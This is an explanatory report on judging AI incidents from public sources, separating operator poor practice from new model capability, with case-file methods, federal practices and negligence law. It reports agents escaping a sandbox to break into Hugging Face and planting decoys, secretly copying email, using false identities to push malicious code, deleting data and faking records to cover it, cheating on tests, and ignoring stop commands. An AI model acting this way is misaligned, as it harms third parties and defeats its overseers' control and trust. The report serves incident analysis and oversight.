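# Telling poor practice from new capability in AI incidents, using public reports

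## The question and the terms it needs

An AI incident is an event in which the use, testing or training of an AI system causes harm or breaches a limit people had set for the system. After a serious incident, outsiders want to know whether the people running the system were careless, or whether the system did something no earlier system could have done. They usually have to work this out from company statements, news reports and sometimes an outside investigation.

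This became a public argument in the summer of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its hacking tests had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Some observers took it as a warning about AI. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing firm Apollo Research, who asked what to expect of much more powerful models if nobody could contain this one. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI later called the episode a "warning shot" for the world. Security specialists who talked to the news site TechCrunch attributed it to human error. According to Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026), a Hungarian account of those interviews, the researcher Martin Boone thought it should never have happened, because a sealed test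 environment should have no internet connection.

An AI incident can involve poor practice, new capability, both, or neither. For *OpenAI agent goes rogue in unprecedented hack*, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society (ACS) asked two practitioners to choose between the two explanations. Troy Hunt, who founded the breach-notification site Have I Been Pwned, said the hack may have been "a bit of a combination of both". Andrew Philp of the security firm TrendAI called it a "capability milestone" and also a "process failure".

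### Words for events

The definition of an incident given above is wide enough to include a shop's chatbot promising customers refunds the shop never authorised. The OECD's definition, quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), is narrower. It requires actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights and obligations, property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a hazard. The wider definition suits this report's question better, because a system can cross a limit without hurting anyone, and the crossing is still evidence about both the staff and the system.

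A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. For example, an assistant addresses an email containing a customer's bank details to a stranger, and a clerk catches it before it is sent. OpenAI disclosed a more troubling near-miss on 18 November 2026. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them.

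The boundary between a near-miss and an incident is less settled than the definitions suggest. The glossary in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which comes from safety engineering, reserves "incident" for events that result in a loss, so an agent that broke out of a test environment and damaged nothing would count as a near-miss. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists this boundary among the unsolved questions, along with whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many. Totals are therefore unreliable. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security firm Mitiga says four AI developers disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October 2026, while his own tally is over 80.

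A control incident is an incident in which an AI agent takes significant action that breaches the limits on its task or human oversight, without instruction from its operator or an attacker. For example, a bookkeeping agent told only to prepare payments might send one. The term follows guidance that three US agencies published in October 2026, summarised by the National Law Review. If a stranger hides a command in a web page and the agent carries it out, that is an incident but not a control incident, because an attacker gave the instruction. The Mitiga executive objects that this exclusion leaves many victims outside the guidance. He has a point about victims, but the exclusion is right for judging what a system does unprompted.

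"Loss of control", the phrase most newspapers prefer, is best kept separate from "control incident". The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), reserves it for scenarios in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The July intrusion was a control incident, but it falls well short of that definition because Hugging Face's own staff had stopped it before OpenAI got in touch.

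### Words for the system and its surroundings

An agent is an AI model with access to tools and freedom to take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. For example, software that is asked to "book me a cheap trip to Leeds" and then searches, compares and pays is an agent, but a chatbot that only suggests trains is not.

The setup is everything people chose around the model: the task, the permissions, the network access, the safeguards, the monitoring and the staffing. For the travel agent, it includes the card's spending limit and whether anybody looks at the bookings.

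A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems, though it may fail to do so. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit security at technology companies, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure", and contrasted them with nuclear plants, which often physically disconnect their systems from the internet. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the July events that it disables certain safeguards when it tests agents in sandboxes. Containing the agent during those tests therefore depends more on the sandbox itself.

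Poor practice is a setup or response that falls short of what a competent operator would have done with the knowledge available at the time. For example, a shopkeeper who goes to lunch and leaves the safe open is following poor practice. Negligence is the legal form of poor practice and has its own tests.

Capability is what a model can do when it tries, in a given setup. A car that reaches 200 km/h on a test track has that capability even if its owner never drives it that fast. Propensity is how often a model does something it can do, in a given setup. For the car's owner, it could be how many of his drives to work go over the speed limit. Both depend on the setup because the same model can do more with a web browser than without one, and may behave differently when its task has no honest solution.

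A capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer or regulator has specified in advance as requiring stronger safeguards. A system can cross a threshold in a routine test without any incident, and it can do something quite new while staying below every written threshold.

### From a wrong answer to something new

Most incidents fit somewhere on a range with five steps.

1. A person acts on a wrong AI answer. A lawyer files a brief containing court cases that a chatbot made up, and never looks them up.
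2. An agent misuses permissions its operator gave it. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, describes a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted 1,206 executive records from an investor's database and invented four thousand fake users to cover the gap.
3. An agent walks through an opening that someone left by mistake. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* has one from the July events: a customer of the infrastructure firm Modal had left an access point open to the internet, and the agent went in.
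4. An agent breaks a control that met ordinary standards. Here the operator did what competent operators do, and the agent got past it anyway, for instance through a previously unknown vulnerability, meaning a software flaw that its maker had not known of or fixed when the agent used it (a "zero-day").
5. An agent does something that no one had known an earlier system to do.

Real cases are harder to place than the list suggests. The investor in the Replit case had written his constraints in capital letters, which seems careful, but written instructions could not stop the agent from using its power to delete. Huang adds that people authorise a task while the agent acts in small operations, each plausible alone, so a record could show 47 approvals without indicating what they would lead to. Even at step two, then, it may be too quick to conclude that the user was careless.

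The border between steps three and four depends on what counts as an ordinary standard. OpenAI's models used a previously unknown vulnerability, which looks like step four. But the flaw was in a service for downloading software packages, and most of the specialists in Origo thought the real mistake was connecting such a service to the sandbox, which would put the event at step three.

Claims of step five also need to specify what is new. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said in WVPE's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026) that the attack showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen from a language model in cyber operations. The Next Web reports that researchers who studied Hugging Face's timeline found the techniques old. Both findings can be true, since the first concerns how little direction the agent had and the second concerns its methods. John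 Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’* that language models are getting good at finding security flaws and will keep getting better. If he is right, the event may be part of a steady trend rather than a sudden advance.

### Why one line is not enough

The five steps are useful for a first sorting of incidents, but they mislead as a scale because they imply that the more ability we attribute to the machine, the less we can blame the people who ran it.

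Several critics of OpenAI objected that talk about the model's capabilities was drawing attention away from the company's conduct. The social scientist Hannes Cools told WVPE that talk of an agent acting on its own takes pressure off the company, since switching off safeguards was a human decision. Timnit Gebru, who directs the Distributed AI Research Institute, complained in a post quoted by The National's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026) that attention had moved to "model capabilities" and away from what OpenAI did. The opposite error is to treat poor practice as evidence against new capability. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reports that security practitioners largely blame missing basic precautions and do not see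 a new milestone in the incidents. They may be right about the precautions, but it does not follow that the incidents mark no new milestone.

An open door is no measure of the strength of whoever walks through it. A strong intruder, equally, is no excuse for an open door. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, made the second point in The National with a chemical company whose unusually potent product eats through its container and spills into the neighbourhood. The potency is real, and people would still ask about the container. (They would also want to know how potent the stuff is, which Chaudhry passes over.)

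So every incident gets two ratings, each with a statement of confidence. The practice rating is a judgement of how far the setup and response fell short. The capability rating is a judgement of how far the system's actions went beyond what earlier systems were known to do. Both ratings are matters of degree, but a two-by-two table shows how they combine.

| | Capability rating low: earlier systems had done as much | Capability rating high: beyond what earlier systems had done |
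|---|---|---|
| **Practice rating good: little or no shortfall** | A known risk that careful work reduces but cannot remove. A well-checked translation tool lets one bad error through. | The gravest warning about the technology. An agent gets out of a well-built sandbox in a way nobody had seen. |
| **Practice rating poor: clear shortfall** | Ordinary carelessness. A firm gives an agent the power to delete the only copy of its customer list. | Two problems at once. An agent uses a needless internet connection to run an attack more self-directed than any before it. |

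The ratings for practice and capability are separate, but the evidence for them sometimes overlaps. If an agent already has open access, the incident doesn't show whether it could have broken in. TechRadar reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had test machines on the live internet because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. The models' presence online therefore doesn't show how well they can escape, though what they did once online can still count as evidence of capability. In such a case, the capability rating for the escape should be "unknown", not "low".

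Propensity, a model's tendency to use an ability, depends on both the model and the setup, so it belongs in a note beside the two ratings rather than in its own row or column. A modest ability that a model uses constantly can do more damage than a remarkable one it almost never uses. Propensity also needs a different remedy, either more training of the model or a task that does not encourage the behaviour.

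Numbers on propensity are rare and easy to misread. Anthropic found three break-ins at real companies in a review of 141,006 test runs, according to The New Indian Express' *Questions we aren't asking of AI*. That is about one in 47,000 of all runs, but if only a few runs offered any way out, the rate among those few was much higher. Collections of incident reports are even worse evidence of propensity. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) audited 22 incidents and found 13 reports stating that the agent carried on when it could have stopped or asked for help. Five did not cover this. The other four included an Anthropic research model that stopped its attack when it found that the machine was unrelated to its exercise. As the audit points out, a report written after something went wrong records the attempt that succeeded, so 13 in 22 is not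 the rate at which agents carry on.

### What hangs on the answer

The response to a poor practice rating is to repair the setup, for example by closing the route, cutting the permissions or having someone on watch at the weekend. These repairs protect one organisation but do little for others that run the same model.

A high capability rating applies to a model wherever it runs. If an agent can do something new in a test, it may be able to do the same for every customer with similar tools, so safeguards have to be strengthened everywhere the model is used. Other developers' models may soon be able to do it too. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports experts' view that freely downloadable models were only months from repeating what OpenAI's had done. Mistaking new capability for poor practice means fixing one laboratory and leaving everyone else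 exposed. The opposite mistake also does harm, since a company can restrict its model for millions of users without fixing the hole in its own test network.

Liability depends mainly on practice. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology that companies should be liable for what their agents do, even if the problems of controlling agents are unsolved. Petra Molnar, a lawyer at York University, told The Indian Express that companies call a system autonomous when the harm is spectacular and a mere tool when the harm is mundane, and that both descriptions shift responsibility away from the company. Capability still matters because it affects what an operator could have foreseen. A competent operator may have had no reason to expect an act that no system had ever performed. That defence weakens after the first public case, so an identical setup a year later can deserve a worse practice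 rating.

Pausing the work is the most drastic response. The Indian Express argues that the case for slowing development becomes much stronger only if systems begin to defeat serious attempts to control them, which is the table's combination of good practice and high capability. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Booth that people should prepare for a world where even best practices are not good enough. Those who share his worry may not want to wait for a clear example before slowing down. Their position is defensible, but it rests on a forecast about later models, and an incident caused by poor practice does little to support that forecast.

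### The order of work

The judgement goes in this order:

1. Build the record from public sources: what happened, when, and who says so.
2. Judge the practice against what a competent operator would have done at the time, and give a provisional practice rating.
3. Judge the capability against what earlier systems had done, and give a provisional capability rating.
4. Separate the model's part from the setup's part, asking what would have happened with another model in the same setup or the same model in a better one, and note what the evidence shows about propensity.
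5. Allow for what the reports leave out, and lower the confidence of either rating where a missing fact could change it.
6. Check whether public alarm or public scorn has moved either rating further than the evidence does.
7. State both ratings with their confidence, and name the facts that would change them.

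## Building the record from public sources

The first step is to record what happened before deciding who or what was responsible. Someone who starts with a conclusion will collect the facts that support it. A case file with fixed fields guards against this, because blank fields still show which facts are missing after news coverage stops.

### The case file

The file has ten fields:

1. Model and version, and whether the public could use it at the time.
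2. Task: what the operator told the agent to do, in the exact words if anyone has published them, and what counted as success.
3. Permissions: the accounts, tools and network connections the agent had.
4. Safeguards: which were on, which the operator had switched off, and why.
5. Actions, in order and with times.
6. Alerts: what set them off, when, and which people saw them.
7. How it stopped: who or what ended it.
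8. Effects: who suffered them, and whether those people have confirmed it.
9. Comparable runs: how many times a similar agent attempted the same task, and how often it did the same thing.
10. Unknowns: the questions still open, and who could answer each one.

Each entry should include a date, the name of whoever first made the claim, and how certain the claim is. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* describes a classification scheme that attaches "known" or "potential" to every label, and those two terms are enough to mark certainty. Where two parties contradict each other, the file should keep both versions.

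A British case shows how a public report can fill in an incident record. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, set advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that AISI deliberately gave them internet access and disabled some of the providers' safeguards to see the most they could do. Those details go under permissions and safeguards. The entry under actions is that one agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The entry for how it stopped is that the maintainer, who was outside the test, refused. Investigators found no resulting harm. Agents took unauthorised real-world actions in ten of the 122 runs.

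Ten in 122 is about 8%. The Eurasia Review writer warns against reading this as a failure rate for commercial products, since ordinary customers don't get agents with safeguards disabled. But without the total of 122, we would have only a startling story about false identities and wouldn't know how common such behaviour was.

The run count also helps when investigators try to reproduce an incident. They can struggle to do so because AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that this problem came up at a May 2026 workshop held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. A single rerun that doesn't reproduce the incident is therefore weak evidence against the original report.

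### Sorting the causes

A list of events doesn't explain why they happened. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan propose sorting possible causes into three kinds. They adapt their approach from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from the crew's error through working conditions and supervision to the habits of the whole organisation.

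System factors are features of the agent that stay the same between uses. They include the training data, the learning method, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that passes text and commands between the model and its tools). Contextual factors, which vary between uses, are the wording of the task, the available tools and the information the agent receives. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. They arise from system and contextual factors and are the most direct cause of the damage.

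To tell contextual, cognitive and system factors apart, an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system (and ideally access to it), and information about its tools. In the paper's example, a customer-support agent looks up people's orders and usually gives good advice, but sometimes gives only generic advice. The log might show that the order database refused a request because the agent had already made too many, which is a contextual factor. Information about the database would confirm whether it limits requests. If the order history arrived but the agent confused two purchases, the error was cognitive. The documentation might instead reveal a standing instruction to keep answers general, which is a system factor. A customer who sees only the bad advice can't tell which of these caused it.

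Logs are most useful when they include the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. In one OpenAI evaluation, an agent wrote in its chain of thought that it planned to cheat by skipping software tests. The paper also cites research in which penalising a model for such thoughts led it to hide the behaviour, so a chain of thought that reveals cheating is better evidence than one that shows none.

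Full access doesn't guarantee an explanation either. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o and found that the model had become excessively flattering. The company could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause it.

The three categories do not correspond exactly to the practice and capability ratings. System factors, for example, include both the system prompt, which is part of the setup, and training, which shapes the model itself. The categories also cover why an agent went wrong, but not how difficult its actions were. The file should therefore record the difficulty of each action and how much human help the agent had, to support the capability rating.

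For a single incident, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* calls for technical logs and organisational context, meaning design changes made after release, documented safeguards, oversight structures and approval processes. Outsiders seldom see these organisational records, although the practice rating depends heavily on them. For example, an investigator would need a staffing record as well as the log to learn that nobody was on duty when an alert went off at 2 a.m.

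Incidents are also hard to compare. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, hosts several schemes that classify incidents by harm or by cause, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. The database includes near-misses, while the OECD's definition of an incident excludes them. No widely adopted system tracks AI near-misses the way older high-risk industries track theirs. Databases are therefore useful for finding precedents when rating capability, but if they contain no earlier case of an agent doing something, it may have happened without being reported.

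### What each source can see

It makes more sense to grade a source separately for each kind of fact than to call it reliable or unreliable.

| Source | What the agent did | How people had set it up | Why the model did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's logs | Strong, within the victim's own systems | None | None |
| Developer's report | Strong, if its logs are complete | Strong, but the developer is describing its own conduct | Partial |
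| Independent investigators with access | Strong, as far as the access goes | Strong, as far as the access goes | The best available |
| Regulators | Potentially strong, often confidential | Potentially strong, often confidential | Weak |
| Press with named sources | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| Press with unnamed sources | Weak until confirmed | Weak until confirmed | Weak |
| Incident databases | Only as good as the reports they collect | Weak | Weak |

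The July intrusion shows that a victim can know in detail what happened without knowing who did it. Hugging Face's forensic analysis reconstructed roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. For days, this record gave no clue to the attacker's identity. In *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Bailey (2026) recalls that Hugging Face treated the attacker as an unknown outside adversary and that many experts he spoke to assumed it was a foreign government.

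The victim's logs are especially useful because the agent didn't write them, as the Mitiga executive points out in TechRadar. He advises treating an agent's account of itself as a claim rather than as evidence. His company sells security services, but the advice is sound. An agent can still put misleading activity into the victim's logs, though. Hugging Face found decoy actions among the real ones, so the number of actions can't be taken as the number of steps towards the goal.

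The developer can see nearly everything, including the task, the permissions, the alerts and the transcripts. But it also has a reputation to protect and chooses what to publish and when, so its admissions deserve more weight than its excuses. For example, OpenAI's statement that it had relaxed some of the models' usual restrictions for the test is credible partly because it exposes the company to blame. A developer's claim that its own model's abilities are unprecedented may be true, but it also advertises the product and makes the failure look harder to prevent.

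A developer may also not know about some of its own incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services which found that people had reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors had caught the rest. A report that "no alerts were raised" is therefore evidence about how well the monitors work as much as about what the agent did.

Independent investigators can check the developer's account if they have the transcripts and the models. They should disclose in their report what access they had, who paid them and whether the developer could edit the text. Regulators may be able to demand documents that a developer would not volunteer, but outsiders might have to wait for a court case or an annual summary to learn anything from those documents.

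The usefulness of a press report depends on its sources. A named engineer who witnessed the incident can supply facts. A named expert who has read only the company's blog post can offer a useful judgement about practice but adds nothing to the record of events. An unnamed insider may know more than either, but readers can't check the account, so the entry stays at "potential" until somebody else confirms it.

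The number of articles repeating a claim adds little support for it if they all rely on the same source. When three US agencies issued guidance on control incidents in October 2026, the National Law Review, The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* all summarised it. For most facts about the guidance, these three articles count as one source, as do fifty news stories that rest on one company statement.

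AI incident databases rely largely on media reports and public submissions, so a database entry can't corroborate the article it came from. Because contributions are voluntary, entries usually lack sensitive material such as chains of thought.

### The federal practices of October 2026

Developers hold most of the evidence an outsider would want, and it can't be published unless someone keeps it. Preserving this evidence is one purpose of *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published on 16 October 2026 by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). "Super intelligence" here means AI, because an executive order told federal agencies to use the new term. The practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

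In a control incident, an agent breaches limits set by its operator, which can be "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures." Because implicit limits count, an intrusion can qualify even if nobody expressly forbade it. An agent can also cause a control incident without affecting anyone outside its own laboratory, for example by defeating a monitor there.

The exclusion for attacker-directed actions covers backdoored models, which someone intentionally built to misbehave, and commands planted in text that an agent reads (prompt injection). The agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, so they don't consider them the primary cause of a control incident. To apply the exclusion, an investigator has to know what the agent read before it acted. Until then, the label "control incident" is provisional. Some cases will be mixed. If an attacker plants a command to copy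 one file and the agent copies the whole disk, the command explains the first step but perhaps not the rest.

The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as in July, when OpenAI's agents were the source and Hugging Face was the target. A control incident can also happen without hacking, for example if an agent moves machinery it should have left alone.

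The agencies also give the example of an agent that exploits "a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error", so the label "control incident" does not determine either of the two ratings.

The ten practices cover five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. To prepare, operators should give agents only the access they need, restrict network connections to an approved list where possible, and build ways to stop an agent quickly. They should also expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". For detection, the National Law Review lists monitoring the model, the software that runs it, the host computer and the network, with logs that agents cannot reach. Recovery includes replaying the incident to check that the strengthened controls would have caught it.

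The part on evidence is close to a list of what the case file needs. Operators should preserve, as far as the investigation requires:

- the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and saved copies from during training
- the environments the agent worked in
- sandbox and network logs
- actions and tool calls that the system rejected

They should also keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that are complete enough to reconstruct what the agent did and the reasoning it wrote. Humans should verify key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them, presumably because a model from the same family might share the blind spots of the one under investigation. Logging rejected actions is valuable because it helps distinguish an agent that was blocked many times before it found a way through from one that got through without searching.

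MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's workshop saw a tension between preserving prompts, outputs and tool records and protecting the sensitive information in them. A log of everything an AI office assistant did may contain the whole office's email. The Mitiga executive thinks the monitoring list is still too short because it leaves out identity, meaning the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. The victim or a third company often holds those records, so they would be a good check on the developer's version of events.

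The agencies want operators to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including companies it only passed through, and to share timelines and transcripts with their responders. They also want operators, after meeting their legal duties, to voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses to NIST and NSA, focusing on the unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies want the public to get details "where appropriate" and as early as feasible. That wording gives companies considerable discretion over what they disclose and when.

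Frances Green, the lawyer who wrote the National Law Review's account, expects the practices to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct anyway. She notes that the practices do not address legal privilege, and advises companies to run investigations under their lawyers' direction where appropriate. This is ordinary legal advice, but it may mean that the public never sees the most candid account of an incident.

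### METR's proposal for independent investigations

In July 2026, shortly after OpenAI's disclosure, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, proposed that outsiders lead the investigation of the worst incidents, or at least review it in depth. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to systematically log cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions and select the most serious for a root-cause investigation. Its Frontier Risk Report had documented 44 such cases two months earlier, based partly on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

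Investigators would first ask which models took part, under what conditions, and with which safeguards active. They would examine how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident, whether it tried to deceive people, whether several copies colluded, and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the origin of the behaviour, asking whether particular training runs had rewarded such behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix addresses the cause or only this instance.

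A full investigation requires far more access than a company's summary provides. Investigators would need to read complete transcripts, interview staff, and run the models themselves to try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also use AI classifiers to search the training data and estimate how often similar incidents occurred in it. For a still deeper inquiry, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers leave out part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. Because a full investigation could take weeks or months, METR proposes narrower ones so that the basic facts can be published sooner.

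Running the models again is the most valuable of these for an outsider. Investigators can use the new runs to estimate how often a reported behavior occurs. They can also change the safeguards while keeping the model the same, which they can't do by reading old logs.

The proposal focuses mostly on the model, however. METR's central questions are what "motives" lay behind the misbehaviour and how training and deployment gave rise to them. Investigators could answer these fully and still learn little about why nobody was watching the test. Interviews with staff could fill that gap if the investigators have a mandate to ask about it. Access is also voluntary, so the company under investigation can refuse or limit it. OpenAI did agree to have METR assess the models' behaviour in the July incident, and METR and the research group Redwood later published findings.

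### What the law requires developers to report

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the May workshop, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, while reporting is formal notice to a designated authority. A reporting law guarantees that an official hears about an incident, but the public may hear nothing.

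| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | A "critical safety incident" | The same, using California's definition | A "serious incident" involving a high-risk system |
| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The national market surveillance authority |
| How fast | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 |
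| Published? | No; anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Annual report by the office | No general duty to publish |
| In force? | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Postponed to December 2027 at the earliest |

The European definition of a serious incident requires actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. AISI's ten runs would not have met it, since nobody found any harm. Separately, Article 55 of the Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice called for the "chain of events" and a "root cause analysis". *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* criticised the EU for not explaining how to do such an analysis or what information to base it on.

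A US Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. Ordinary cybersecurity reporting duties may also apply to an AI incident, regardless of what AI laws require.

Bailey claims that none of the three states with frontier AI laws (California, Illinois and New York) would have required OpenAI to report the July intrusion. He doesn't argue the point, so it needs checking against the wording. California's law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

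- Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury. Nobody has reported an injury from the July intrusion.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The statute sets the scale at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight is among the listed routes, so July fits the type but, on the damage reported, comes nowhere near the scale.
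- Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury. Again, there was no reported injury.
- A model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The last of these doesn't require an injury, and Bailey's claim could fail on it. The exception for evaluations might not apply, because OpenAI's evaluation was meant to measure hacking, which is a different behaviour from deceiving OpenAI. The other conditions are harder to meet. The agents got out through a software flaw, which isn't obviously a deceptive technique, and the known decoys were in Hugging Face's systems rather than OpenAI's. Lawyers could also argue at length over whether the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic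 risk.

So Bailey is probably right about California, though he is more certain than the text justifies. Evidence that the agents had misled OpenAI's own monitors could change the answer. New York's amended act uses California's definition, so the same reading applies, but the act was not in force in July and could not have required a report. The claim about Illinois's SB 315 depends on that law's own definition and starting date.

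California exempts these reports from its public records law. If OpenAI filed one about July, the state would not have to release it, and the annual summary would leave out the company's name.

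## Judging the practice

The case file records what the operator did. The next step is to compare that with what a competent operator would have done with the knowledge available at the time. Five questions, taken in order, make the comparison manageable:

1. What did the operator know beforehand, or what should it have known? Earlier incidents, published research and the operator's own tests all count. Anything dated after the event does not.
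2. Which precaution was ordinary or cheap? Competent operators already take the ordinary ones. A cheap precaution costs little compared with the harm it guards against, even if hardly anyone takes it.
3. Was that precaution missing, or was it present and defeated? A missing lock counts against the owner, but a picked one may not.
4. Did anything raise an alert, and did somebody act on it?
5. Would the precaution have prevented the harm? If not, leaving it out may still be bad practice, but it didn't cause this incident.

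It isn't always obvious whether a precaution was missing or defeated, because many operators rely on telling the agent what not to do. Huang describes a Meta researcher who asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. The agent's memory system dropped that instruction, and the agent began deleting emails and continued while she sent stop commands from her phone. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, calls relying on a model's good behaviour negligent and compares it to guarding against disloyal staff by hiring only nice people. If an instruction was the only safeguard, it is fairer to say that the control was missing rather than defeated.

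Alerts are also easy to misjudge, because an operator can keep complete logs that nobody reads. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 84% claimed to have visibility into how AI systems reach their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Korman's test is whether the operator would have caught the agent. An outsider can often tell just by comparing the date the agent acted with the date somebody noticed.

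### Negligence and the cost of care

In common-law countries such as the United States and England, someone who sues for negligence generally has to prove four things:

- Duty: the defendant owed the claimant reasonable care.
- Breach: the defendant took less care than that.
- Causation: the harm would not have happened without the breach, and the link between them is not too remote.
- Damage: the claimant suffered a loss that the law recognises.

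The practice rating is closest to breach, so an operator can get a poor rating without being liable to anyone, for instance if its agent broke into a company and left without doing damage. Duty may also be disputed when the victim is a stranger to the developer. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who has subpoenaed OpenAI, says in ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* that developers have a legal responsibility to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks, including during testing. Bonta is running an investigation, however, and a court could disagree with him.

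In TechRadar's *‘Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame’*, Bernard Montel of the security firm Tenable suggests holding developers "strictly liable under consumer protection or negligence laws". Strict liability differs from negligence because a company pays for the harm however careful it was, so a court that imposed strict liability would not be finding that the company had been careless.

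To decide how much care is reasonable, American courts sometimes use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In January 1944 a barge called the Anna C broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank with a cargo of flour. Her attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Had he been aboard, he could have called for help in time to keep her afloat. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of the harm (P) and the size of the loss (L). A precaution is due when

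B < P × L.

The barge's owner had to bear part of the loss because the harbour was crowded with wartime traffic and keeping a man aboard during working hours was a small burden compared with the risk.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a closed network for hacking tests would cost a developer $2 million a year. Without the network, there is a 5% chance each year that an agent will cause a $100 million loss. The expected loss is 0.05 × $100 million, or $5 million a year. That is more than the network would cost, so under the formula the developer should take the precaution.

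This assumes that the closed network removes the whole risk. If it only halves the risk, it saves an expected $2.5 million a year and is still worth buying. It breaks even if it cuts the yearly risk by two percentage points, since 0.02 × $100 million is $2 million. An outsider who doubts the 5% figure can therefore ask whether the yearly risk was above 2%. If it was, and the network would have removed it entirely, leaving the network out was careless.

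Losses to strangers count in full, although they may never appear in the developer's own accounts. The relevant probability is the chance of at least one incident across all the runs. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a post-mortem by an Israeli company that runs hacking tests for AI developers, puts the rate of its own incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. The company runs at least thousands of simulations before each model's release. At a rate of exactly one in 10,000, a batch of 5,000 runs would have a 39% chance of at least one incident.

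Outsiders rarely have figures as good as these. Hand conceded in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) that the burden of care is the only one of the three quantities anyone can estimate, and often not even that. The formula is most helpful when the burden and the expected harm are far apart, as when a check that takes an afternoon would have kept an agent out of a stranger's database.

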